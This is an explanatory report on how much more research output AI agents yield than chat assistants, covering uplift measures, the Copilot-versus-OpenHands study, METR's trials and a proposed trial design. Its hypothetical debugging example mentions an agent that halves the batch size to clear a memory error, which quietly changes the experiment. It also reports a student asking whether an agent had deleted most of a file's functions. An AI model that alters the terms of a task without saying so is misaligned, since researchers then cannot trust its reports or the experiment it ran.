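# How much more research gets done with AI agents than with question-answering AI

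## Chat assistants, agents and how their help is measured

Researchers use large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two main forms. A chat assistant answers questions in text or code, and the person who asked then runs the code and makes the changes. An agent is the same kind of model running in software that lets it edit files, run commands, observe the results and choose its next step without a person relaying each one. This software, called a scaffold, supplies the tools, a memory of what has happened so far, and a loop that lets the model act repeatedly. Chat assistants spread among programmers from late 2022, and coding agents followed from early 2025. Estimates of how much more work people get done with agents than with chat depend a good deal on what is counted.

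Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, want to know how much agents add to research because many of them regard the ability to act as the dangerous part of advanced AI. Some, such as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose doing research, including safety research, with AI that only answers questions. Doing so would slow their work only slightly if agents add little, but if agents add a lot, these researchers may fall behind developers who use them. AI is already speeding up the development of more capable models, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

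### One failing script, twice

Suppose a researcher is training a small language model and her script crashes after a minute. It has three faults, but she can see only the first because each hides the next. The text-processing step produces a token number for which the model has no entry. Once she fixes that, the run will run out of memory on the graphics card. With both fixed, the loss (the error that training should reduce) will turn into "not a number" after eighty steps.

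With a chat assistant, she copies the error message and forty lines of code into a chat window. The assistant explains the mismatch and writes a corrected line. She pastes it into the file, restarts the script, waits, gets the memory error, and copies that back too. Each fault takes at least one round of this, and more if the first guess is wrong or the assistant needs a file she left out. The assistant writes the explanations and fixes, while she installs the packages, edits the files, runs the code, reads the output, and decides what to pass on and when to stop.

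With an agent, the researcher writes a single instruction to get the script to complete 500 steps with a falling loss, without changing the data or the model size. The agent opens the files, runs the script, reads the error, edits the code and runs it again, dealing with the second and third faults without her help. She comes back to a summary and a list of edits. She still has to check the work, which isn't trivial. An agent can get rid of a memory error by halving the number of examples per update, which changes the experiment, and she has to spot this among edits she didn't make.

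Real users divide the work in much the same way. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) watched 20 students solve programming tasks with GitHub Copilot, which at the time combined chat with autocomplete, and with OpenHands, an open-source agent. In both cases the AI wrote most of the first version of the code, usually from a task description the student had pasted in. Copilot users then set up the software environment themselves, which one said took around eight minutes, and always ran the code by hand. OpenHands users rarely mentioned the environment and asked the agent to run the code and show them the changes. In this small study, the agent mainly took over running and debugging, since the chat assistant already did most of the writing.

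### A scale of autonomy

Chat assistants and agents are two parts of a wider range of AI tools. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) distinguish three kinds of coding tool: autocomplete, which suggests the next lines as a developer types; "sync" agents, which a developer supervises in real time; and "async" agents, which take a whole task and return when they have finished. They add that the distinction between sync and async agents is becoming less clear, since products such as Codex and Claude Code can work either way, depending on the size of the task and how closely the developer supervises it.

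Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort systems by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They put copilots and chat prompts at the operator level, where the person does the planning and the AI helps on request. The two schemes fit together roughly like this:

| Form of help | What the person does | User's role | Under a non-agentic restriction |
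|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Types, accepts or rejects suggestions | Operator | Stays |
| Chat | Asks, copies, runs, reports back | Operator | Stays |
| Agent supervised live | Watches, redirects, approves edits | Collaborator or consultant | Goes |
| Agent left to run | Sets the task, reviews the result | Consultant, approver or observer | Goes |

The terms used in this area are inconsistent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions, includes a scale that reserves the word "agent" for fully autonomous AI, but also notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. On that scale, the "consultant" is the AI, whereas Feng and colleagues use the word for the human.

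Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, is more useful than the labels. Developers can place the same model at any level by choosing what it may do before it must consult someone. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency. A program with a terminal and a browser has more agency than one that can only call a calculator, but it has less autonomy if it keeps stopping to ask for feedback while the calculator program runs unsupervised all day.

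A non-agentic restriction is a rule or design that lets an AI answer questions but not act in a loop with tools. It removes the tools that change files and run commands, and it stops results from returning automatically to the model, so the model no longer picks its next step based on what just happened. The model keeps its knowledge and reasoning. The restriction is somewhat stricter than the operator level, where an AI may still carry out an action once the user approves it. Requiring approval before every command would be milder and would presumably keep much of the time saved, since approving a command takes less effort than copying it, running it and copying the output back.

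Bengio and colleagues break agency into intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness. Their proposed system would have few affordances and no goals, which goes further than switching off an existing model's tools. They concede that a user can easily turn a question-answering system into an agent by asking it how to reach a goal and then telling it what happens after each action. The researcher with the chat window was doing this by hand, for one bug. In principle, a user can pass every error message to the model, but each round requires a person's attention, so rounds that nobody has the patience for don't happen.

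### Four working arrangements

The evidence on AI and research output involves four arrangements:

- a person alone
- a person with a chat assistant
- a person with an agent
- an agent alone

The gap is people's output with an agent divided by their output with a chat assistant, for the same people, tasks, hours and underlying model. The model must be the same because agents arrived later than chat assistants and often came with better models. If someone switches from an old chat assistant to a new agent with a better model and doubles her output, part of the increase comes from the model, and she would have kept that part if only non-agentic AI were allowed.

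Hardly any studies measure how much more research gets done with agents than with question-answering AI. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no earlier work had directly compared copilots and agents. In their own comparison, they could not use the same model for both, because Copilot users picked from several models while the agent, OpenHands, ran only on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Most researchers wanted to know whether AI helps at all, and the natural comparison for that is a person with no AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is a randomized trial of this kind. When the random assignment allowed AI, developers could use any AI tools they liked. Most used Cursor, an editor with both a chat window and an agent, so the result reflects a mixture of the two. The observational work by Demirer and colleagues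 has a different problem. It compares agents with autocomplete, leaving out chatbots because people use them on many platforms and for much besides code.

Tests of agents alone are less direct evidence of how much more research gets done with agents than with chat assistants. METR's *研究*, a list of publications by a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do autonomously, includes RE-Bench, which gives agents and human experts the same machine-learning engineering tasks. A high score shows that an agent can do such work unaided, but the test doesn't measure what a researcher could do with the same model in a chat window. The list also includes a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI tools had raised the value of their work 1.4 to 2 times. These are self-reports about AI tools in general, and METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the gain.

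The ratio of output with agents to output with chat can sometimes be estimated indirectly. If chat raises a group's output to 1.2 times what it is without AI, and agents raise it to 1.8 times, then output with agents is 1.8 / 1.2 = 1.5 times output with chat. The output without AI cancels out only if both figures come from similar people doing similar tasks with equally good models. The ratio of a 2023 result for students to a 2026 result for professionals has no clear meaning, because both the people and the models differ.

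### Uplift and the two clocks

Uplift is output with a given kind of AI help divided by the same people's output without it over the same amount of time. An uplift of 1 means no effect, 2 means twice as much output, and anything below 1 means the help reduced output. The unit of output can mislead. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can inflate counts of code lines or pull requests (proposed changes that await review) when it writes wordier code or when people split the same work into smaller pieces. They therefore had developers define the tasks before random assignment and then measured how long the tasks took.

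Studies that measure time usually report the percentage change in it, which must be converted to uplift. Becker and colleagues calculate this change by dividing the average completion time with AI allowed by the average with AI disallowed and subtracting 1. If the change is S, uplift is 1 / (1 + S), so their main result, that tasks took 19% longer with AI, becomes 0.84. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) gives a later estimate of 18% less time for developers who had also taken part in the first trial, but METR considers it unreliable. Changes in output don't need to be inverted, so the 26% productivity gain that Demirer and colleagues cite from field experiments with autocomplete is a ratio of 1.26.

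| As reported | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks take 19% longer | 1 / 1.19 | 0.84 |
| Tasks take 18% less time | 1 / 0.82 | 1.22 |
| 26% more tasks in the same time | 1 + 0.26 | 1.26 |
| Tasks take 50% less time | 1 / 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Tasks take 80% less time | 1 / 0.20 | 5.00 |

The last two rows show why converting time saved to speed matters for agents in particular. Large savings are all close to 100% when expressed as time saved, and an increase from 50% to 80% looks modest even though it raises the speed from twice to five times the original.

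Active human time is the minutes a person spends instructing, checking and working, excluding waiting. Elapsed time runs from start to finish and includes the AI's running time. The two are close for chat, because the person takes part in every step, but they can differ substantially for agents. Chen and colleagues timed Copilot sessions from beginning to end, but for OpenHands, the agent, they counted only the time from its last action before each user message to its first action after it. Students who solved their task spent an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 with OpenHands, or 27.9 including the agent's running time. The agent's uplift over Copilot was therefore 2.0 by active human time and 0.9 by elapsed time.

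Active time is the better measure if the person has something useful to do while the agent runs, such as directing a second agent, and elapsed time is better if she has to wait or if the next decision depends on the result. Machine-learning research also has a minimum elapsed time, since a six-hour training run takes six hours whoever launches it. Active and elapsed time also get mixed up in the records. Some developers in METR's later study found it hard to report their time on a task because they had worked on something unrelated while the agent ran.

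### Old tasks, new tasks and value

Even accurate timing isn't enough to measure how much AI helps, because people with better tools choose different work. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes three quantities. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the work people did before they had it. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their current work would take without AI. Uplift in value is how much more their output is worth once they can change which tasks they do.

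METR gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. She still splits her time evenly between the two, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests a day. Her original output took 8 hours and would now take 6, an uplift of 1.33. Her new output takes 8 hours and would have taken 12 without AI, an uplift of 1.50. The increase in value falls between these figures. If value equals the square root of the product of documents and pull requests (so that a surplus of one can't fully make up for a lack of the other), it rises from 4 to about 5.66, an uplift of 1.41.

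These three figures are close enough that confusing them does little harm, but they differ much more when the saving is large. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, and everything else stays the same, the same engineer using the same tool could truthfully report an uplift of 1.67 on old tasks, 2.24 in value or 3.00 on new tasks.

The extreme case is what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people take on only because AI has greatly reduced the work involved. In *Formal Uplift*, which works out the mathematics, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) give an example. One of them began building personal apps once an agent could produce a working one in a single attempt. The agent cut months of work to minutes, but he had built almost no such apps before, which is evidence that they weren't worth much to him. For tasks like these, uplift on new tasks can exceed the gain in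 value by an arbitrarily large factor.

The ordering, with old tasks lowest and new tasks highest, assumes that people divide their time to get the most of whatever they value and correctly judge how much time AI saves them on each task. METR notes that in practice people act on the uplift they perceive, and that this and other complications could even reverse the order. Value also needs a definition. Cunningham and Whitfill mention that one can simply take a ratio for profits, revenue or the number of papers produced, though a count of papers is a poor measure of progress on a research problem.

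The same reasoning applies when the baseline is chat instead of no AI. Estimating how long a research team's current work with agents would take with chat alone overstates what the team would lose if it were restricted to non-agentic AI, because the team would drop the experiments that were only worth running when they took almost no effort. Using the work the team did when it had only chat understates that loss, because it leaves out whatever agents made worth attempting.

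## Experiments comparing one kind of AI help with another

A few experiments give every participant AI and vary the kind of help, which is closer to the choice between agents and question-answering AI than a comparison with no AI. An early example, *RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), studied programmers using autocomplete and chat. Chen and colleagues cite it as evidence that a model's benchmark scores may not predict how much it helps its users. But neither tool runs the code, so *RealHumanEval* couldn't measure how much it helps to hand over that step. *Code with Me or for Me?*, which compares GitHub Copilot with the agent OpenHands, is a more direct test.

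### Twenty students and two tools

Chen and colleagues ran their study in April and May 2025 with 20 students who used Copilot at least once a week but had never used a coding agent. Sixty percent had three to five years of professional programming experience, and another 15% had more. Each student had 40 minutes for a task with Copilot and 40 minutes for another task of the same type with OpenHands, in random order. They worked remotely, in their own time, for a $35 gift card.

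There were three types of task. The research and analysis tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. One was to produce a dataset of at least 50 home sales in Pearl City, Hawaii, and analyze when to sell and which home improvements pay off. The other two types, fixing bugs and adding features, came from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source Python projects. In one of these, two data-splitting tools in the machine-learning library scikit-learn displayed a memory address instead of their settings. Chen and colleagues picked problems that existing agents had failed to solve alone, so that a person would have something to add.

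Each of the 20 students did one task with each tool. They solved 5 tasks (25%) correctly with Copilot and 12 (60%) with OpenHands (p = 0.02), so they produced 2.4 times as many correct solutions with the agent. The paper describes this as a 35% increase, meaning 35 percentage points. Nobody solved either data-analysis task with Copilot, because scraping the data from the web and then analyzing it took too long.

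### Counting the failed attempts

The paper reports that correct solutions took students much less active time with the agent, OpenHands, than with Copilot, but slightly more elapsed time. These figures exclude the time students spent on the 15 of 20 Copilot attempts and 8 of 20 OpenHands attempts that did not produce a correct solution.

Correct solutions per hour, including time spent on failed attempts, would be a fairer measure, but calculating it requires assuming how long those attempts lasted. If they all ran to the 40-minute limit, students produced 5 correct solutions in 12.1 hours with Copilot and 12 in 10.9 hours with OpenHands. If they lasted as long as the successful ones, the totals are 8.4 hours with Copilot and 9.3 with OpenHands.

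| Measure | Copilot | OpenHands | Agent's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions out of 20 | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Active minutes, correct solutions only | 25.1 | 12.5 | 2.0 |
| Elapsed minutes, correct solutions only | 25.1 | 27.9 | 0.9 |
| Correct solutions per elapsed hour, failures lasting 40 minutes | 0.41 | 1.10 | 2.7 |
| Correct solutions per elapsed hour, failures lasting as long as successes | 0.60 | 1.29 | 2.2 |
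| Correct solutions per active hour, failures lasting as long as successes | 0.60 | 2.88 | 4.8 |

An advantage of 0.9 by elapsed time becomes about 2.2 to 2.7 when failures are included. The higher figures probably exaggerate the advantage, because the time limit makes slow work count as failed work. A student using Copilot who was nearly done after 40 minutes might have finished with another half hour, but scored the same as one who had made no progress.

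All of these numbers are also very uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of 2.4, calculated from the counts alone, runs from about 1.0 to 5.6. The saving in active time is based on only 5 solutions with Copilot and 12 with OpenHands. It is 12.6 minutes, with a standard error of about 6.8 calculated from the standard errors that Chen and colleagues report. That alone would not reach the usual threshold for significance. They report p = 0.01, presumably because their statistical model also adjusts for which problem each student had. This adjustment matters because the OpenHands average may include data-analysis solutions, while the Copilot average includes none.

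### Where the agent saved time, and what it made harder

Most of the saving came from setting up the software environment and from debugging. One student spent eight minutes on setup with Copilot, which would account for nearly two-thirds of the average difference if that student was typical. Setup mostly happens once per project, so it makes up a much smaller share of a study that takes weeks than of a 40-minute task. Debugging recurs whenever the researcher changes something, so that part of the saving should carry over better to longer studies.

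Some of the saving came from OpenHands looking through the project's files by itself, rather than from running code. Some Copilot users had to spell out details or work out the instructions themselves before the chat assistant could help. A non-agentic restriction could still let an AI open files while forbidding it to change them or run anything.

Chen and colleagues suspect that students spent most of their remaining 12.5 minutes with OpenHands working out what it had done, and less time writing instructions. They couldn't measure this precisely, but they cite earlier work in which programmers spent 22.4% of their time verifying autocomplete suggestions, and they expect verification to be a heavier burden with agents.

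The students' survey answers fit this, with 55% saying they understood Copilot's output better, although the result wasn't quite significant (p = 0.07). One student asked OpenHands whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. Another hadn't expected it to create ten files of more than 1,000 lines each. One student said the bad code and the errors made Copilot's changes understandable. Poor understanding might be a bigger problem for a researcher than for these students, because someone fixing a bug can usually run a test to see whether the fix works, but there is often no such test for whether an experiment measured the right thing.

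The students agreed strongly that OpenHands let them do tasks they couldn't have done before, and they found it less mentally tiring. They were divided on whether it was faster, which roughly matches the elapsed times. They still tended to prefer Copilot for future use.

### How far the Copilot result can be trusted

Several features of the study probably made the agent look better than it would in a clean comparison. Three of the four authors list an affiliation with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. To their credit, they published their analysis scripts and reported many results unflattering to the product, but the study still needs an independent replication. Participants could also choose which model to use with Copilot, which may have affected the results. Chen and colleagues regard the alternatives to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini) as similarly proficient,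 but anyone who picked a weaker model would have widened the gap for reasons unrelated to whether the AI was an agent. OpenHands also had a web browser, which must have helped with scraping data. A chat assistant can have web search without being an agent, so some of the advantage on those tasks might remain if agents were restricted.

Other features of the study put the agent at a disadvantage. The students knew Copilot well but were using OpenHands for the first time, and agents had already failed on the problems they were given. Copilot's chat panel also offered an agent mode, which proposed edits and terminal commands for the user to accept, so the Copilot condition wasn't strictly chat. This probably mattered little, since the recordings show that Copilot users always ran their code by hand. Students also had nothing else to do while OpenHands worked (one complained of just sitting there),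 whereas a researcher could have started on something else.

The tasks also differ quite a bit from alignment research. Students worked on code they hadn't written, in libraries as large as the plotting package matplotlib, and one said the agent made it possible to do the task without knowing how the package was organized. A researcher who has spent a year in her own codebase needs less of that help. Chen and colleagues add that real tasks can take days, and that giving people a finished task description leaves out the planning. The study is decent evidence that agents beat copilots on short, unfamiliar coding tasks in the spring of 2025, but weak evidence of how large the gap was. Newer models could have narrowed the gap since then, because chat users have less debugging to do when the code is better, or widened it, because agents can work for longer without help.

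### A change of model on a fixed research task

A more recent experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), used a task much closer to what machine-learning researchers do. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model). People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

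This figure measures how quickly people reached a given result, and the difference between their final results could be much smaller or larger. Suppose the script initially took 60 minutes and the Opus 4.6 group got it down to 20 in eight hours. The Fable 5 group might reach 20 minutes after 4.4 hours, use up the easy improvements, and finish at 17. The final running times would then differ by only 15%, despite the speed-up of 1.8. The figure also counts only active human time and leaves out waiting for test runs, which could take up a large part of the day on a task that consists of running a script repeatedly.

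The pilot's random assignment was between models, so it doesn't estimate the gap between agents and chat, but it is useful for judging studies that do try to estimate it. Changing the model made people 1.8 times as fast on this task, close to the advantage of 2.0 times in active time that OpenHands had over Copilot. If a team's output doubles after it moves from chat to an agent, a better model could therefore account for nearly all of the increase. The exact figure is tentative because it comes from a single task. METR published the work as a research note, a format it uses for unpolished updates that have had less review than its research posts.

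The method is arguably more valuable than the number. Because the task is fixed, participants can't switch to work that suits the AI better, which removes the problem of old and new tasks. They also don't have to work without AI. That matters because METR, in its follow-up to the 2025 trial, saw a significant increase in developers who declined to take part because they might have to work without it.

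### A trial with thousands of developers

A much larger experiment also compares models. Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, registered a trial with 6,806 employees of an IT services firm in India, of whom they expected about 5,000 to attend. The trial has three groups:

- 849 people with no AI
- 2,977 people with GitHub Copilot restricted to Claude Haiku, a weaker model
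- 2,980 people with GitHub Copilot and a choice of Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus

Each participant works for two blocks of three and a half hours, with seven programming tasks in each. The tasks add features to an internal application whose source code the firm has never put online, so neither the participants nor the models can have seen it. Participants can submit code as often as they like, but learn only how many hidden tests it passed. In one block they get a formal specification, and in the other they have to work out the requirements from the transcript of an interview with a non-technical colleague. Bennett and colleagues predict that AI will help less with the transcripts. If they are right, the result would be somewhat relevant to research, where problems seldom come with a specification.

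The trial's registration was last updated on August 10, 2026, two days after the listed end date, and contains no results. It also doesn't specify whether participants could use Copilot's agent mode. Either both AI groups had a mixture of chat and agent help or neither had an agent, so the difference between them will measure the value of stronger models.

Two of the trial's methods would be worth copying in a comparison of chat with agents. First, Bennett and colleagues removed any task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt when given the formal specification. Such tasks would tend to hide any advantage an agent has, because a chat user only has to copy the answer. Second, the researchers have the same models attempt every task without a person, which will show how much the participants added.

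### A trial that would isolate the ability to act

An experiment to measure what researchers lose when their AI can only answer questions would give everyone the same model and tasks, and randomly assign whether the model can act. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* sets out four designs for studying AI help, which compare people with and without AI, people using one model and people using its successor, people with AI and AI alone, and skilled and unskilled users. None of them varies the tools while keeping the model fixed. METR's pilot compares successive models, and would need only one major change to test this, which is to use two versions of the same model, one that can act and one that can only answer questions.

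Two groups would be enough to measure a total gap, but agents differ from chat assistants in more than one way. Four groups could separate the differences:

| Group | AI opens files and web pages itself | AI runs commands | Who starts the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | No | No | Person |
| Chat with read access | Yes | No | Person |
| Agent with approval | Yes | After the person approves | AI, subject to approval |
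| Unrestricted agent | Yes | Yes | AI |

The gap between plain chat and chat with read access measures the value of letting the AI find its own context, which a restriction could still allow. A well-designed restriction would lose only the further gain from moving to an unrestricted agent. The group with approval would show how much of that loss a milder rule avoids. It probably avoids less on long runs, because a researcher has to keep coming back to approve the next step.

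The task should have a score that can be measured at any point in the day, such as a script's running time. Participants who don't finish then still contribute data, and nobody has to guess how long they would have taken. Some alignment research is harder to score, such as finding out why an experiment gave a strange result or designing a test for deceptive behavior. Experts could grade written reports on these tasks without knowing which group produced them. Leaving these tasks out would probably overstate the advantage of agents, because agents help most where there is code to run.

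Participants should be researchers who already use both chat and agents. Each should work under more than one condition, on different tasks and in random order, because researchers differ a lot in speed and comparing people with themselves removes much of that variation. Everyone should have the same computing budget. Otherwise, if an agent launches forty training runs while its user is away, the measured benefit will include the effect of the extra hardware as well as the agent's ability to act.

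A participant in the chat group could turn the chat assistant into an agent by writing a short script that sends every error message to the model and runs whatever comes back. To keep the conditions separate, the organizers would have to forbid such scripts and check the logs. They would also need screen recordings to measure active time, since METR found its time measurements unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. Banning parallel agents would make timing easier, but it would also remove one of the main ways people benefit from agents.

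Researchers who rely on agents might refuse to take part if they could be assigned chat. They presumably gain the most from agents, so without them the experiment would underestimate the gap between agents and chat. Bennett and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by not telling participants which AI they had until they first logged in, after the firm had removed everyone's existing tools. An AI company could do the same with its own staff, though few companies would want to give up a week of research for it.

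If completion times vary as much as they did among the correct solutions in the Copilot study, a trial with separate groups would need roughly 12 completed tasks per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold gap. It would need about 35 per group for a 1.5-fold gap and about 175 for a 1.2-fold gap. These figures are rough and probably too low, because the 40-minute limit cut off the slowest attempts. Having each person work with both kinds of AI help would reduce the number of tasks needed.

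Such a trial is affordable, at about $112,000 before computing costs. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* puts the cost of 50 one-hour tasks at around $10,000, or $200 an hour, and two groups with 35 eight-hour tasks each would need 560 hours. According to the post, the cost could be up to ten times higher if the participants are experts in a field such as AI research, which would bring the total to about $1.1 million.

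Even a well-run trial of this kind would miss the experiments that researchers attempt only because they take little work with an agent. To include those, an organization would have to assign whole teams to use either chat or agents for several months, let them choose their own projects, and have outside experts judge the results. Teams vary even more than individuals do, and few organizations have more than a dozen teams working on comparable problems, so only a very large difference would be detectable.

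## Randomized trials of AI help against no AI

Most randomized trials of AI for programmers compare people who are allowed to use it with people who are not. These trials are the best evidence on whether AI help saves time at all, but they can't directly show how much more agents help than chat does. The trials from 2022 to 2024 mainly tested autocomplete, and those since 2025 have tested mixtures of tools that include agents.

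### Trials from the autocomplete years

The best-known early trial is *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* by Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023). They asked 95 programmers to write a basic web server in JavaScript, and those with GitHub Copilot took 56% less time, an uplift of about 2.3. The confidence interval is very wide, from 21% to 89% less time, or an uplift between 1.3 and 9, according to *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a critique of how studies measure time saved. Becker and colleagues note that the task was unlike most software work and probably resembled a lot of the model's training data, which would have helped Copilot.

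In the summer of 2024, Google randomly assigned 96 of its engineers to do a more realistic task with or without three AI features (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024, *How much does AI impact development speed?*). The task was to build a service that logged messages, starting from ten files containing 474 lines of unfamiliar code. The engineers with AI took about 21% less time, an uplift of about 1.27, though this estimate also has a large confidence interval.

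The largest of these studies, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), measured ordinary work over several months. It combined experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, covering 4,867 developers. Those who used Copilot completed 26.08% more pull requests per week, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%. The estimate is rough despite the large sample because output varied greatly from week to week and many developers didn't take up the tool. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks.

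Because take-up was low, Cui and colleagues had to estimate the effect on Copilot users from the difference between everyone offered it and everyone else. Suppose 60% of the people offered a tool use it, nobody else does, and the whole group's output rises by 15.6%. If the offer makes no difference to people who ignore it, users' output must have risen by 15.6 / 0.6 = 26%. This figure applies to people who chose to use the tool and may not hold for others. At Microsoft, the gains were concentrated among junior staff and recent hires. Senior developers, who are probably the better guide to experienced researchers, showed no clear gain.

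None of these trials measures the effect of chat alone. Cui and colleagues describe Copilot as a tool that suggests code completions. Two of Google's three features completed code or adjusted pasted code. The third, as Paradis and colleagues describe it, took a written instruction and proposed an edit at the cursor, which is closer to chat but isn't a conversation about why an experiment failed. These results are therefore weak evidence about question-answering AI. Researchers restricted to non-agentic AI would still have both autocomplete and chat, which would presumably help at least as much as autocomplete alone.

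Trials of chat are easier to find outside programming. In one by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, management consultants with GPT-4 produced better work in 25% less time on tasks the model did well. The experimenters also chose a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 did badly. On that task, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got it right 84.5% of the time, while those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and got it right 60% of the time. Lijo calculates that the time saved was worthwhile only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes. In research, it can easily take longer than that.

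### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues at METR studied how AI affected experienced developers working on code they knew well. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years and paid them $150 an hour. The projects were mature, averaged over 1.1 million lines of code, and had high standards for contributions. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and split any task longer than about two hours into smaller ones.

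For each task, a developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden, usually recording their screens. They reported their own working time, including time spent on changes after another developer reviewed the code.

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect of AI with this equation:

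log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is everything else that affects the time. The percentage change due to AI is e^β − 1. The forecast predicts completion times well, so including it makes the estimate of β more precise. It also corrects for a chance imbalance, since the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106 for the other tasks. Dividing the average times would have shown tasks taking 34% longer with AI. After the adjustment, they took 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

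The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economists and machine-learning experts had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. After the study, the developers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. If tasks actually took 1.19 times as long with AI but felt as if they took 0.80 times as long, the developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If the true slowdown was only 2%, the factor is still almost 1.3.

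METR (2025) considered emphasizing this gap instead of the slowdown when it publicized the results. The gap is arguably the more robust finding, because it would remain even if AI had almost no effect on speed. It is also a good reason to distrust self-reported gains, although we can't use one study of 16 people to calculate how much to correct other people's reports.

The developers' forecasts correlated well with how long tasks took, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings. They overestimated AI in general but had some idea of which tasks suited it, and that knowledge caused problems in METR's next study.

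### Why AI may have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations using screen recordings, interviews, surveys and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer for ten. They warn against relying heavily on any single comparison, because the study was too small to test so many.

The researchers consider five causes of the slowdown likely. One is over-optimism about AI. Developers did not have to use AI when it was allowed, so it should not have slowed them down if they had judged its value correctly. Another is that the developers already knew their projects very well. AI slowed them down more on familiar types of task, and less where they needed documentation or other help. One developer using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time thought AI had saved three hours.

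The other three likely explanations are about the AI itself. It performed poorly on large, complex projects, and it lacked knowledge the developers had never written down, such as which odd-looking line kept old data working. It was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor, 75% said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour working with AI on a problem before discarding the result and solving the problem by hand.

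The ten unresolved explanations are a mixture of possible flaws in the experiment and possible effects of AI:

| Possible explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The experiment encouraged too much AI use | Some developers said so, but those using AI normally were slowed down too |
| The tasks were unusual | They were normal work, but on the short side |
| AI led developers to do more per task | 47% more code per forecast hour (p = 0.16), but less slowdown among those who reported doing more |
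| Developers chose the order of tasks | No reports that this favored either condition |
| Heavy AI users stayed away | None said so during recruitment |
| Developers traded speed for ease | Mixed reports on effort; 69% kept using Cursor afterwards |
| First drafts were worse with AI | 15 minutes of fixes after review against 9, not significant |
| Developers used the tools badly | No clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor |
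| AI responses were slow | Waiting took about 4% of their time |
| Developers could have got more out of the models | They usually generated only a few thousand tokens |

The evidence on practice with Cursor shows how much one developer can change these comparisons. At first, only one developer appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience with it. That developer seemed to work faster with AI, which suggested that the skill might take a long time to build. A second developer then told METR that they had misreported their experience and had over 100 hours. AI had slowed this developer down, and adding their tasks reduced the estimated speed-up for experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero.

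Becker and colleagues found little support for the remaining six explanations. Developers who used similar editors in both conditions still took 24% longer with AI. Developers rarely broke the rules, with three violations in 54 recordings of tasks without AI. Those who finished every assigned task took 21% longer with AI. Other ways of measuring time and estimating the effect gave similar results. Most developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

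Several of the likely causes would apply less to a researcher writing a new experiment in a few hundred lines of code. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects. But a researcher modifying a large training system that her team has maintained for years would be in much the same position as these developers.

### Neither a test of chat nor a test of agents

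The developers used a mixture of AI tools, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of coding agents, although it is sometimes cited as evidence that they slow people down. Developers used Cursor's agent or "composer" mode on 55% of the tasks where AI was allowed, its chat on 48%, and autocomplete on the vast majority. They could also use chatbots such as ChatGPT in a web browser.

The figures for agent and chat modes add up to more than 100%, so developers must have used both on some tasks. In the recordings that METR labeled in detail, developers used no AI on 16.4% of the tasks where it was allowed. If that share holds for all such tasks, they used at least one of the two modes on at most 83.6%, and both on at least 55 + 48 − 83.6, or about 19%. On those tasks, a developer could have asked the chat for an explanation and then had the agent make the change, so the completion time alone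 can't show which mode helped.

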